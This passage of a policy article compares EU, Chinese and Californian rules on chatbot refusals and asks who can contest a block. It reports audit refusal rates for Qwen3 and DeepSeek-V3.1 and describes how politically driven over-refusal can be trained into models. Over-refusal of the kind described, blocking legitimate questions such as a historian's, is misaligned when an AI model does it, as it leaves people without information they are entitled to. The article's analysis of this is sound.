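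The Chinese models' refusals in the audit by The Future of Free Speech are consistent with these rules. Alibaba's Qwen3 refused 25 per cent of the requests for arguments and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 21 per cent, both well above China's 5 per cent limit. But the companies may not have broken the standard, because the refusals all concerned subjects sensitive in China, and Chinese testers would probably list many of the same requests as ones to refuse.

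Alibaba's cloud business and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard, so they presumably know what regulators expect. But the audit can't separate the effect of the standard from that of other Chinese laws or of the models' training text. The standard itself affects that text, because it bars companies from using any data source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or unhealthy. A model may therefore give a poor answer about Tiananmen because it learned little about the subject rather than because its developer trained it to refuse.

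The rules may also affect users outside China. TC260 defined the covered services as those offered to the public within mainland China, so a company could in principle remove the political refusals from the version it exports. But the safety test applies to the model's answers before any further processing, so a company that relied only on a separate filter for Chinese users could fail it. This gives developers a reason to train political caution into the model, which would then also affect anyone who downloads it.

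### Who can challenge a refusal?

The table compares the European and Chinese rules with California's SB 243.

| Rule | Who defines the forbidden content? | Does it limit over-refusal? | Can the user contest a block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU copyright directive | The legislature; copyright owners identify the works | Yes: lawful uploads must stay available | Yes: a complaint, human review, and a mediator or court |
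| EU nudification ban | The legislature | Not in Parliament's account of it, though courts can require proportionality | No special procedure in that account; a court challenge to the law is possible |
| China's AI standard | State agencies set broad categories; companies write the test questions | Yes: at most 5 per cent of a sample from the company's own list | Only through a general complaints channel |
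| SB 243, California | The legislature, but it left "suicide content" undefined | No | No special procedure; a First Amendment challenge is possible |

Copying the directive's complaint procedure for chatbots would take fairly little staff time. In the earlier example, a filter wrongly blocked 49,995 of 10 million requests. If users complained about one in 100 of those blocks and each review took five minutes, the reviews would take about 42 hours, or roughly one working day for five people. A review may come too late for a student with an essay due tomorrow, but it would help later students if the company also corrected its filter.

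A Chinese user who objects to a refusal is in a much weaker position. The 2025 standard requires companies to accept complaints and set a deadline for handling them, but it doesn't require anyone to reconsider a refusal or provide an independent review. Trying again can also be risky. The 2024 version called for measures such as suspension when a user entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 version lets each company choose the number, provided it announces the rule. A historian who keeps rewording a question about Tiananmen could therefore lose access to the chatbot.
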